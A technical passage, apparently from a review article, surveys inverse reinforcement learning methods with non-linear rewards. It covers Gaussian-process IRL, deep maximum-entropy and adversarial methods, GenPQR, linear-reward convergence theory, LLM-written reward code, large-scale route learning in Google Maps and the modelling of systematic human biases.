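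Levine and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated highway, where one demonstrator drove fast except near police cars. The conjunction method's policy averaged a speed of 2.376, almost the same as the demonstrator's 2.375, and its feature expectations were 0.027 away from the demonstrator's. The policies from maximum margin planning and MMPBoost averaged only about 1.06, and their feature expectations were 0.096 and 0.090 away. Those from Abbeel and Ng's method were 0.164 away, little better than a random policy's 0.184.

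To help MMPBoost, Levine and colleagues also tried starting it with only one feature, which they knew to be relevant, and letting it add the others through boosting. Its average speed rose to 2.538, but it often sped past police cars. They suggest this is because MMPBoost's classifiers use only the states on the planner's path and the demonstrated path, whereas the conjunction method uses the whole state space to choose a reward.

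Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that the conjunction method needs hand-made component features, doesn't suit continuous states, and works only if conjunctions can express the reward. The method also assumes that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy. A later Bayesian version, *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infers which conjunctions are useful and also keeps the reward linear in them.

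### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It makes the function's values at any set of points jointly normal, and a formula called the kernel gives the covariance between any two of them. If the kernel treats two points as similar, the function probably has similar values there. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), model the reward in this way, as a function of the features. Their basic kernel for two feature vectors $x$ and $x'$ is

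$$k(x, x') = \alpha \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i (x_i - x'_i)^2\Big).$$

The variance $\alpha$ sets the typical size of the rewards, and $\lambda_i$ is the relevance weight of feature $i$. Two states that differ only in feature $i$ must have the same reward if $\lambda_i$ is zero, but their rewards can differ freely if it is large. The police example needs substantial weights on both $a$ and $b$, while the weight on an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the car, should be zero.

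The weight on a feature in a linear reward makes more of that feature either better everywhere or worse everywhere, whereas a relevance weight determines only how much the feature can matter, so speed can be good in one situation and bad in another.

The algorithm doesn't learn a separate reward for each state. It learns the rewards $u$ at a limited number of inducing points, which are chosen feature vectors, and calculates the rest from

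$$r = K_{r,u}K_{u,u}^{-1}u.$$

Here $K_{u,u}$ holds the covariances among the inducing points, and $K_{r,u}$ holds those between all the states and the inducing points. Suppose the only feature is the distance to the nearest police car, in car lengths, and the inducing points are at distances 0 and 4, where the reward for driving fast is −1 and +1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the formula gives a reward of about −0.69 at distance 1. At distance 10 it gives almost zero, because both inducing points are too far away to have much influence.

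Once the kernel and the inducing points are fixed, this reward is again a weighted sum, with the similarities to each inducing point as its features. The method is more flexible than a linear one because it learns the kernel, and hence these features, from the demonstrations.

To find the rewards and the relevance weights, the algorithm maximises the sum of two terms:

$$\ln P(D \mid r) + \ln P(u, \theta).$$

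$D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\theta$ contains $\alpha$ and the relevance weights. The first term is the maximum-entropy likelihood, which allows for occasional mistakes, with $r$ calculated from $u$ as above. The second term is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}u^\top K_{u,u}^{-1}u - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|K_{u,u}| + \ln P(\theta) + \text{constant}.$$

Its first part penalises assigning different rewards to points that the kernel treats as similar, and its second part favours kernels that treat more points as similar.

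Two inducing points that differ in a single feature show how this selects features. Suppose first that their rewards are −1 and +1. If the feature has a large relevance weight, so that the points are uncorrelated, the first two parts add up to −1. If the weight is small, so that the correlation is 0.9, the total falls to −9.2, so the algorithm favors the large weight. Now suppose that both rewards are +1. The total is still −1 with a large weight but rises to 0.3 with a small one, so the algorithm favors the small weight.

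Taken too far, this preference breaks the method. If all the relevance weights and all the rewards shrink towards zero, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln|K_{u,u}|$ grows without limit, so the highest-scoring solution is one in which no feature affects the reward. Ordinary Gaussian-process regression avoids this because it must fit measured outputs, but here the rewards are unknown. Levine and colleagues prevent the collapse by adding a little noise to the positions of the inducing points and using a prior on $\theta$ that penalises kernels under which one point's reward determines another's. A further penalty pushes the relevance weights of unhelpful features towards zero.

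### The objectworld experiment

To test the method, Levine and colleagues created objectworld, a grid with coloured objects in random cells. Each object has an inner colour and an outer colour, and the agent can step in four directions or stay in place. Each action has a 30% chance of moving the agent in a different, random direction.

Only outer colours 1 and 2 affect the reward, and all inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors. The reward is positive in cells that are within three cells of an object with outer colour 1 and also within two cells of one with outer colour 2. It is negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero everywhere else. If $a$ stands for being near colour 1 and $b$ for being near colour 2, this is the same pattern as in the police example. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the benchmark with values of +1 and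 −1, which makes the reward exactly $-a + 2ab$.

For each cell, the learner receives the distance to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, which gives $2C$ continuous features for $C$ colours. Another version of the test replaces each distance with binary features that indicate whether it is below 1, below 2, and so on up to the width of the grid. On a 32 by 32 grid, two colours give 4 continuous or 128 binary features, and twelve colours give 24 or 768.

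The demonstrations were eight-step paths drawn from a maximum-entropy policy, so they were imperfect. The researchers varied the number of paths from 4 to 128 with two colours, then the number of colours from 2 to 12 with 32 paths. They measured the suboptimality gap of the best policy under the learned reward, on the training grid and on four new grids with objects in different places. They repeated each test eight times.

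With 16 or more paths, the Gaussian-process reward led to policies as good as those from the true reward, including on new grids, and adding distractor colours hardly affected it. Linear maximum-entropy learning improved with more data but never did as well. A prior favouring small weights helped it ignore the distractors, but it still could not represent the reward. The yes-or-no features nearly supply $a$ and $b$ directly, so with those features its main limitation was that it lacked their product. With continuous features it also had to approximate the distance thresholds with a weighted sum of distances, and it did even worse.

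The conjunction method could express the reward, and Levine and colleagues tested it with the yes-or-no features it requires. But it also did consistently worse than the Gaussian process, probably because the demonstrations were imperfect. It assumed every action was optimal, so it built an overly complex reward to justify the mistakes too. MMPBoost, LEARCH, maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's method did worse than the three main methods.

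Objectworld therefore shows the effects of the two assumptions separately. One method failed because its reward was linear, and another because it treated mistakes as preferences. The test also favours the Gaussian process. The demonstrations were generated with the noise model it assumes, and Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that would be difficult for linear methods. They expect maximum-entropy learning to do about as well as the Gaussian process when features that make the reward linear are already known.

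Other researchers adopted the objectworld benchmark. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) confirmed that linear maximum-entropy learning can't capture its reward well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) called the 2011 method the state of the art on the benchmark. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still used a 32 by 32 objectworld, with 50 objects.

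### Human drivers and police cars

Levine and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated three-lane highway, using demonstrations from both people and a program. The other vehicles were civilian and police cars and motorcycles, all moving at the same constant speed. The demonstrator could change lanes and drive up to four times as fast as the traffic. The task was to drive as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. The features were the driver's speed, the driver's lane, and the distances to the nearest vehicle of each kind in front and behind, so the learner had to discover that the reward depended on the combination of speed and distance to police.

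With demonstrations from the program and yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process did only slightly better than the other methods on the training road, but much better on new roads. The other methods had learned rewards that produced reasonable behaviour on the training road but depended on the wrong features, for instance because of where the police cars happened to be. With continuous features, the linear methods had trouble even on the training road.

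The human demonstrations contained mistakes, but the Gaussian-process reward still reflected the intended behaviour more accurately than the others, and correctly penalised high speed near police. The method did about as well with human demonstrations as with those from the noise model. Levine and colleagues conclude that the noise model reasonably describes how people err. That is fair for this task, but people were in a simulator, following a simple rule the researchers had given them. The result doesn't establish that the model describes people who have a mistaken belief or repeat the same error.

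### Two lines of work come together

Before 2011, researchers had mostly relaxed one assumption at a time. MMPBoost, LEARCH and the conjunction method learned non-linear rewards, but still looked for one that made the demonstrator optimal. Maximum-entropy learning allowed for noisy behaviour but used a linear reward. Levine and colleagues believed their method was the first to combine a probabilistic model of imperfect behaviour with a reward that is non-linear in the features.

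Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method had already dropped both assumptions in 2007, but it doesn't use features, so the rewards it learns for one map don't apply to another. The 2011 method can calculate a reward for a new objectworld from the distances to its objects.

LEARCH also didn't require perfect demonstrations. Suppose a person drew a path that took an unnecessarily wide curve around some rocks, across uniform grass. A shorter path over the same grass has a lower total cost whenever the cost of grass is positive, so no cost function can make the drawn path optimal. The original procedure keeps lowering the cost of grass anyway, which makes the cost map less accurate for other demonstrations. Ratliff and colleagues rescaled the visit counts of the two paths so that a difference in length alone no longer changed the costs. They also replaced the drawn path with the lowest-cost path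 in a narrow corridor around it. Both changes improved predictions on new paths. They handle small errors well but, unlike a noise model, don't give the probability of a wrong turn.

### The remaining limits

The Gaussian process still needs someone to supply the base features. Bobu and colleagues note that the chosen features limit which rewards a method can learn, however flexibly it combines them. If no feature records police cars, even a tree or a Gaussian process must give the same reward for driving fast past a police car as for driving fast on an empty road.

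Computation also limits the method, because the algorithm has to invert $K_{u,u}$ at every step of the optimisation, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of inducing points. Using all 1,024 cells of a 32 by 32 grid would make each inversion take about a thousand times as long as using 100 points. In principle, a reward with only two levels needs only two well-placed points, but nobody knows beforehand where to place them. Levine and colleagues used the states in the demonstrations and some random ones. Covering the possible feature values with so few points becomes harder as the number of features grows.

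The search for the best relevance weights can also get stuck at a local optimum. For continuous features, Levine and colleagues used an alternative kernel that can represent sudden jumps in the reward, but it makes this problem worse. They had to restart the search from several random points to find a good solution consistently.

Later work has continued to automate the choice of features while keeping the reward linear in them. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generate polynomials of the state variables, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $xy$, and select the useful ones. Matching the averages of $x$ and $x^2$ also matches the variance of $x$. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) likewise builds a reward from a small number of non-linear functions of the state, using only the states in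 the demonstrations. Such lists of features are manageable when the state consists of a few positions and speeds, but a camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 50 million products of two different pixels, and hardly any of them means anything by itself.

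## Neural-network rewards and the price of giving up linearity

A neural network doesn't need a list of feature combinations in advance. It calculates intermediate quantities, called hidden units, from its inputs, and training adjusts what each unit measures. Take the driver who goes fast except near police cars, with $a = 1$ for going fast and $b = 1$ when no police car is near. One hidden unit is enough to represent this driver's reward:

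$$h = \max(0,\ a + b - 1), \qquad r = -a + 2h.$$

The unit $h$ equals 1 only when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so it replaces the product $ab$. The reward is still a weighted sum, now of $a$ and $h$, but the network learns $h$ during training instead of the researcher specifying it.

In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner trained such networks with the maximum-entropy noise model. If $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights and $r_s$ for the reward it gives state $s$, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

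$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mu_\theta(s)\big)\,\frac{\partial r_s}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $\mu_D(s)$ is how often the demonstrator visited the state, and $\mu_\theta(s)$ is the model's expected visit frequency under the current reward. By the chain rule, the difference in visits determines which states' rewards should rise, and the derivative $\partial r_s / \partial \theta$ converts that difference into changes to the network's weights. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, computes this derivative. A linear reward is a network without hidden units, so its derivative is the feature vector $\phi(s)$, and the formula reduces to the difference in feature totals used in linear maximum-entropy learning.

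The police example shows what the hidden unit adds. Suppose a police car is near half the time and all rewards start at zero. The driver spends half the time in state (1,1) and half in (0,0), while the model predicts a quarter of the time in each of the four states. The actual share of time minus the predicted share is +0.25 for (1,1) and (0,0), and −0.25 for (1,0) and (0,1). The gradient for the weight on $a$ is therefore $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$, as is the gradient for the weight on $b$, so training never changes a linear reward. The weight on $h$ gets a gradient of +0.25, because $h$ is non-zero only in (1,1).

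Wulfmeier and colleagues compared a network with two hidden layers against the Gaussian-process method, using demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. On objectworld, the network eventually performed as well but needed more demonstrations, and it overfitted slightly more when they added distracting colours. They then designed a harder benchmark, Binaryworld, in which every cell of a grid is randomly red or blue. The inputs for a cell are the colours of the nine cells in the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of them are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

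Recolouring a single cell can turn the best block into the worst. A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar rewards, so it smooths away this pattern unless it has examples of most of the 512 possible blocks. Conjunctions also do badly, because each describes one arrangement of colours rather than a count. The network recovered the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations. Once the network is trained, its running time doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations, whereas a Gaussian process has to compare each new state with all its inducing points.

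In a final experiment, Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the designed features with a map showing only which object stood where. The network had to compute distances and neighbourhoods from this map, using small filters that slide across it. With enough extra demonstrations, it came close to its performance with the designed features.

### Planning at every step

To compute $\mu_\theta$, the algorithm must solve a planning problem under the current reward after every update. This is quick on a grid of 1,024 cells with known transitions. It is infeasible for a robot arm with seven joints, whose positions vary continuously and whose designers can't specify exactly how a plate will slide against a rack. A linear reward has the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the sum $Z$ over all paths, not from the form of the reward.

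Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated the sum from samples. Their method uses a cost $c_\theta$, the negative of a reward, and approximates

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)},$$

where $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_M$ are movements that the robot has actually made and $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability density with which its controller produces each one. Dividing by $q$ corrects for movements that the controller makes unusually often. Because the robot tries the movements out, nobody has to supply a model of the physics.

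A poor choice of $q$ can make the estimate of $Z$ inaccurate. Suppose random movements push a peg into a hole once in 1,000 attempts, and success lowers the cost by 7. Each success counts $e^7 \approx 1{,}100$ times as much as a failure, so successes make up just over half of $Z$. But a batch of 100 random movements has a 90% chance of containing no successes, and the estimate will then be about half the true value. Earlier sampling methods kept $q$ fixed, and in Finn and colleagues' simulations extra samples generally didn't help them.

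Guided cost learning first improves the controller a little under the current cost, so that the robot's movements shift towards the ones that dominate $Z$. It then updates the cost using all the movements so far, and repeats both steps. It never solves a complete planning problem before updating the cost.

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, after guiding its arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently into a slot of a dish rack. A cost they had written by hand for this task had produced a fast, aggressive motion that cracked a plate. In the other task, the robot had to pour almonds into a cup that it could locate only from camera images. They compared the method with relative-entropy IRL, an earlier sampling method. They measured success with the controller that the robot had learned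 alongside the cost, and also with a new controller trained on the finished cost.

| Task and form of cost | Relative-entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, original controller | Guided cost learning, new controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | – |

The last row is weaker evidence against linear rewards than it looks, because the result depends on which features the linear reward used. The "affine" cost was the squared length of a linear function of the raw inputs, such as positions, velocities and camera features. Multiplied out, it is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. The result therefore shows that raw inputs and their pairwise products are poor features for pouring. It leaves open whether someone could have designed good features by hand, which is the work the network was meant to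 avoid.

The fall from 84.7% to 34% is more worrying. Inferring a reward is supposed to be useful because the reward can be reused, but on the harder task this one mostly failed when the robot reused it. Finn and colleagues explain that the learned cost was accurate only near the movements the robot had sampled. They suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost, which gives up the main advantage of inferring a reward over copying the demonstrations.

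### Discriminators instead of rewards

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced a method that trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the learner from the demonstrator. The discriminator outputs $D(s,a)$, the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. The learner treats $\log D(s,a)$ as a cost to minimise, so it seeks out state-action pairs typical of the demonstrator. Training alternates between the two networks, with the discriminator updated on new data as the learner's behaviour changes.

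Abbeel and Ng's loop already used its weights as a classifier of this kind, but a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can't distinguish the driver in the police example from a learner that speeds only next to police cars. A network can distinguish them because only the learner is ever in state (1,0).

If $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the occupancy measures of the learner and the demonstrator, the best possible discriminator is $D = \rho_\pi / (\rho_\pi + \rho_E)$. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the objective that the learner then minimises:

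$$\min_\pi\ D_{JS}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi).$$

$D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. $H(\pi)$ is the policy's causal entropy, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective encourages randomness. When $\lambda = 0$ and the two distributions match exactly, the learner earns as much as the demonstrator under every reward, linear or not. Feature matching guarantees this only for rewards that are linear in the chosen features.

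The improved guarantee comes with the loss of a usable reward. When the match is perfect, $D$ equals $\tfrac12$ for every pair, so the cost is $\log \tfrac12$ everywhere and no longer distinguishes one pair from another. The discriminator is useful during training, but the final result is only a policy.

### Recovering a reward that can be reused

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward would survive. Theirs outputs the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator, in the form

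$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the learner takes action $a$ and $f$ is a network. At a perfect match $D = \tfrac12$ again, but this now requires $f(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which still varies between actions.

A reward that can depend freely on states and actions may just be the policy in another form, because the reward $\log \pi$ explains any behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a short proof. If the reward is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the value of a state under the noise model is $\ln \sum_a e^{\log \pi(a \mid s)} = \ln 1 = 0$. Every future is then worth the same, so only the immediate reward affects the choice, and it reproduces the policy exactly. For a driver who takes road A nine times in ten and road B otherwise, this reward is −0.1 for A and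 −2.3 for B, whatever the driver's reasons were. It would still favour A if roadworks turned A into a dead end.

To prevent this, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s, s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The terms in $h$ have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can absorb the part of $f$ that reflects where actions lead. The algorithm then discards $h$ and keeps $g$, which depends only on the state. In the two-road town, a state-only reward can represent a preference for being on the main road, but not the reshaped driver's preference for joining it. When Fu and colleagues substantially changed the environment's dynamics and trained new policies on the recovered rewards, their method greatly outperformed earlier ones.

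A reward is called disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in some set. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a condition for recovering such a reward. The true reward must depend only on the state, and $P - I$, where $P$ is the transition matrix, must have rank one less than the number of states. This is the highest rank possible, because multiplying by $P - I$ cancels any constant added to every state's value. When the condition holds, the recovered reward works under any dynamics as the discount factor approaches 1.

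The guarantee thus requires the reward to depend only on the state, a new restriction in place of linearity. Such a reward can't express a preference about how to reach a state, such as braking gently, unless the state records how the agent got there. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, consider this restriction too strict. They let the discriminator use actions, but first map states and actions to a representation that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible. In four simulated tasks with changed dynamics, their rewards were closer to the true ones than those of other adversarial methods and led to higher returns.

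### Starting from the policy

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes deliberate use of the trivial reward $\log \pi$. Its method, GenPQR, first trains any ordinary classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions. It then converts the logarithms of the predicted probabilities into the one reward that meets a condition set by the user. In the simplest case, the user states that some reference action $a_0$, such as doing nothing, always has a reward of zero. The method then solves

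$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma\, E\big[Q(s', a_0)\big], \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_0).$$

For a single choice between roads A and B, with B as the reference, this gives $r(A) = \ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1 \approx 2.2$, the same answer as maximum-entropy learning. For sequences of choices, repeated regression on the recorded transitions estimates $Q$. The method requires neither a planning loop nor known dynamics, and the reward doesn't have to be linear.

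The researchers compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns part of its answer only from moments when the demonstrator took the reference action. In simulations with 200 trajectories and a rare reference action, the mean squared error in the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common reference action, the errors were close, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. As the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error grew to more than 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

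These errors are low because the simulations satisfied the condition. On real data, the user has to know the reward of doing nothing, and demonstrations can't confirm it. The error bound also worsens when the demonstrator rarely takes some actions, since the logarithm of a tiny probability is hard to estimate. The method therefore has difficulty with nearly perfect demonstrators, which were the ideal case for the earliest methods.

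### What the linear form had provided

Linear maximum-entropy learning has a convex loss, as *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, so a search that keeps going downhill can't get stuck in a poor solution. Networks lose this property, even with only two weights. Suppose a network gives the main road a reward of $uv$, the product of its weights, and the data fit best when this reward is 1. The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), gives a reward of 1.56 and fits worse. A convex loss is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends. However, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that even with linear rewards, maximising the likelihood is generally not a convex problem when actions have random outcomes, although the min-max formulation behind maximum causal entropy remains convex.

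The same 2026 paper, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, contains the strongest recent argument for linear rewards. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Earlier bounds for IRL fell only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing the bound to a tenth therefore takes 10 times as many demonstrations instead of 100 times as many.

The main idea of the proof is fairly simple. With a linear reward, the loss is $J(w) - w \cdot f$, where $J(w)$ is the best achievable value under weights $w$, including the entropy bonus, and $f$ is the demonstrator's vector of feature totals. A finite dataset affects the loss only by replacing $f$ with an estimate $\hat f$. Setting the gradient to zero in both cases and subtracting gives, near the solution,

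$$H(\hat w - w^*) \approx \hat f - f,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. The variance of an average over $n$ trips is proportional to $1/n$, so the squared error in the weights is too.

The driver who takes road A with probability 0.9 has one weight, whose true value is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Both $H$ and the variance of a single choice are $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The variance of $\hat w$ is about $0.09/(0.09^2 n) \approx 11/n$, so the typical error is 0.33 after 100 trips and 0.033 after 10,000.

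Most of the proof shows that this approximation holds for finite datasets, including in problems with continuous states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that, when outcomes are certain and the true reward is linear, no method can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors. If the true reward isn't linear, the estimate approaches the best linear substitute at the same rate, but the gap between that substitute and the true reward doesn't shrink. Their theorem requires that any change in the weights would change the behaviour, and it doesn't cover network rewards, which they leave for future work. They report no experiments.

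They point out that the features can be pretrained representations as well as hand-designed terms. For instance, a network trained on other data could turn a camera image into 100 numbers, and the demonstrations would determine only the reward's weight on each number. The guarantee then applies to a reward that is highly non-linear in the pixels. It doesn't apply if the same demonstrations also train the network, as in Wulfmeier and colleagues' method.

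Linear weights are also easier to interpret, as with the taxi model's weights, which are penalties in seconds. Nobody can read guided cost learning's cost functions this way, since they had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters in its simulated tasks. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses linear rewards partly for this reason. Its procedure helps non-specialists turn a task description into measurable quantities, such as trip duration, cost and peak acceleration, and remove the redundant ones.

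Their method sets the weights without demonstrations, by asking people to compare pairs of hypothetical trips. If a person prefers trip $x$ to trip $y$, the weights must satisfy $w \cdot (x - y) \geq 0$, which cuts the set of possible weights with a flat plane. The method picks each pair so that the cut passes near the middle of the set, and the number of questions it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of weights. The cuts are flat only if the reward is linear. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method with users, so it is better evidence that designers still find linearity attractive than that the resulting rewards are good.

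### Fitting accidents of the data

Hand-chosen features also rule out many false explanations of a demonstration. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues give the example of a person showing a robot how to carry a cup around a laptop. The person wants to keep liquid away from the laptop, but a flexible reward could fit the demonstration equally well by favoring upright cups or curved paths. A linear reward with few features besides distance to the laptop can represent far fewer of these false explanations.

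Finn and colleagues had to add their own restrictions to prevent this. One penalizes costs that change abruptly from one moment to the next. Another penalizes costs that rise as a demonstration proceeds, since a person placing a plate normally gets steadily closer to the goal. Even so, they couldn't learn a cost directly from image pixels, because the demonstrations left too much about the cost undetermined.

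A recent comparison on human data suggests that small models still do better when demonstrations are scarce. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used 26 recorded walks through a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles, 18 of them for training. Its reward depends on the distance, in a curved space, between a state's features and a single learned point. With 15 parameters, this model predicted visitors' paths better than a neural network with 1,601. Its reward isn't linear in the features, so the result supports using few parameters rather than using a linear reward. The evidence is weak because the test set had only four walks.

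### Teaching the features first

Bobu and colleagues propose a compromise in which a person teaches the robot each feature and the robot then learns a reward that is linear in those features. To teach "close to the laptop", the person starts with the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems safe. The feature's value should fall steadily along this path, called a feature trace. A network learns the feature from pairs of states in the trace, by learning to give the earlier state the higher value. A trace of 31 states contains 465 such pairs, so a few traces provide a lot of data. Demonstrations are then needed only to determine the reward's weights.

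They tested this on a robot arm with seven joints, whose raw state had 27 coordinates. The true reward depended on one, two or three features, such as height above the table, distance from a laptop and distance from a person. Their method received up to 10 traces per feature and one to three demonstrations. A deep maximum-entropy network received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, which contained more data points. When the reward depended on one simple feature, the network eventually learned a good reward too. With two or three features, the method that used taught features learned rewards closer to the true one and produced better movements than the network did.

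Those teachers knew how the algorithm worked. Bobu and colleagues also recruited 12 people who didn't, and had them teach features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. When the robot lacked only one feature, learning it from the novices still led to more accurate rewards than the deep network. When the robot had to learn all the features from them, the method had no reliable advantage. The comparison favored the network, which learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, but errors in several learned features evidently add up. The method also requires someone who knows what the relevant features are and can show them, which is easy for distance but may not be for a feature such as "comfort".

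### Rewards written as program code

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a language model's general knowledge to rule out implausible rewards. Given demonstrations and random behaviour, the model writes several short Python functions that should score the demonstrations higher. An evolutionary search keeps the functions that separate the two best, gives the model the states that a function scored wrongly so it can write a corrected version, and repeats. If necessary, the system also trains an agent on the best function and adds the agent's behaviour to the negative examples, in case the agent has found a loophole in the function.

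Rewards written as code can combine features freely and stay readable. For example, the reward of the driver who avoids speeding past police takes two "if" statements. But searching over programs gives up gradients as well as convexity, and in simulated robot tasks the search took about 2,000 language-model calls per task.

On BabyAI, a set of small grid puzzles with goals such as opening two doors in order, the method used 8 demonstrations per task, and generative adversarial imitation used 2,000. In the test that combined many tasks, agents trained on the code succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 31% for adversarial imitation and 95% for agents trained on the true reward. On a custom puzzle that doesn't appear in public code, the success rates were 35%, 20% and 79%, in the same order.

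The difference in data is large, but the programs had two advantages. They received a table listing the type and colour of the object in each cell, while the adversarial method's reward model worked from images. The puzzles also end on success, so the researchers used only the last state of each demonstration as an example of what to reward, and the programs needed to describe just the goal.

The advantage was smaller with continuous movements. On a simulated four-legged robot, the code-based rewards led to average returns of 5,707 and 6,085, depending on the language model, compared with 5,521 for adversarial imitation with 200 demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers, they led to lower returns than adversarial imitation, 5,809 and 5,921 against 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language models had trouble reasoning about so many numbers,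 and they expect networks to remain better suited to raw images. The language models were GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026, so the gap on the humanoid may already be out of date.

### Routes in Google Maps

The largest study on real behaviour, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023), examined which routes people choose, as the Pittsburgh taxi study had. It used hundreds of millions of recorded trips on road networks with hundreds of millions of states, a problem roughly a thousand times larger than Pittsburgh's.

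At this size, repeated planning is the main obstacle. The researchers compressed the road graph and divided the world into regions that separate machines could process in parallel. They also chose better starting values for the backward pass of maximum-entropy learning. That pass repeatedly multiplies a list of path weights by the same matrix, as a standard algorithm for finding eigenvectors does, and it finishes sooner if the starting weights are close to the final ones.

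The new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, is a compromise between two ways of planning. A deterministic planner finds the single best route with little computation, but treats every other route as an error. A model with noisy choices fits real drivers better, but has to account for all the alternatives. The algorithm models noisy choices for a limited number of steps, the horizon, and uses the deterministic planner for the rest of the trip.

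Several older methods differ mainly in this horizon. With a horizon of zero, the driver takes only the best route, as in maximum margin planning. With a horizon of one step, the driver makes one noisy choice and then drives perfectly, as in the per-action model with $Q^*$. With no limit, the noise covers the whole path, as in maximum-entropy learning. In Ziebart and colleagues' three-path example, half the traffic takes the shared road when the horizon is one step, and two thirds takes it when the horizon is two steps and includes the choice at the fork. A longer horizon takes more computation, so the user can decide how much computation to use for greater accuracy.

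The final system improved route quality by 16–24% at global scale. Barnes and colleagues believe theirs is the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting.

The study does little to support the claim that linear rewards made early IRL impractical. It attributes its scale entirely to computational innovations, and both linear and network rewards require the expected visits that make planning so computationally demanding. It also built on the classic algorithms. However, the 16–24% gain comes from the whole system, so it doesn't show which form of reward is better.

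Data on this scale also weaken one of the old objections to linear rewards, that having one feature per road segment normally requires far too many demonstrations. If there are as many trips as segments and each trip covers 50 segments, the average segment appears in 50 trips. A separate reward for each segment can then reflect that drivers avoid a particular street, even if no designed feature explains why. Quiet lanes would still appear in few trips and new roads in none, so their rewards would have to come from features they share with other roads.

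## Modelling systematic mistakes

Most methods that replace the linear reward with a neural network still assume that people's errors are random, as in the Boltzmann-rational model. Random errors mostly cancel out over a long record of behaviour, but a systematic mistake goes in the same direction every time, so a longer record makes it look more like a preference.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day but regrets it and wants to quit. A noise model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

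### Building the mistake into the planner

Every IRL method assumes some planner, a procedure that turns a reward into behaviour. To handle a systematic mistake, researchers write a planner that makes the mistake, with adjustable numbers $b$ that set its kind and strength. They then infer the reward and the bias together:

$$P(R, b \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid R, b)\, P(R)\, P(b).$$

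Adding up the probabilities over all values of $b$ gives the probability of each reward.

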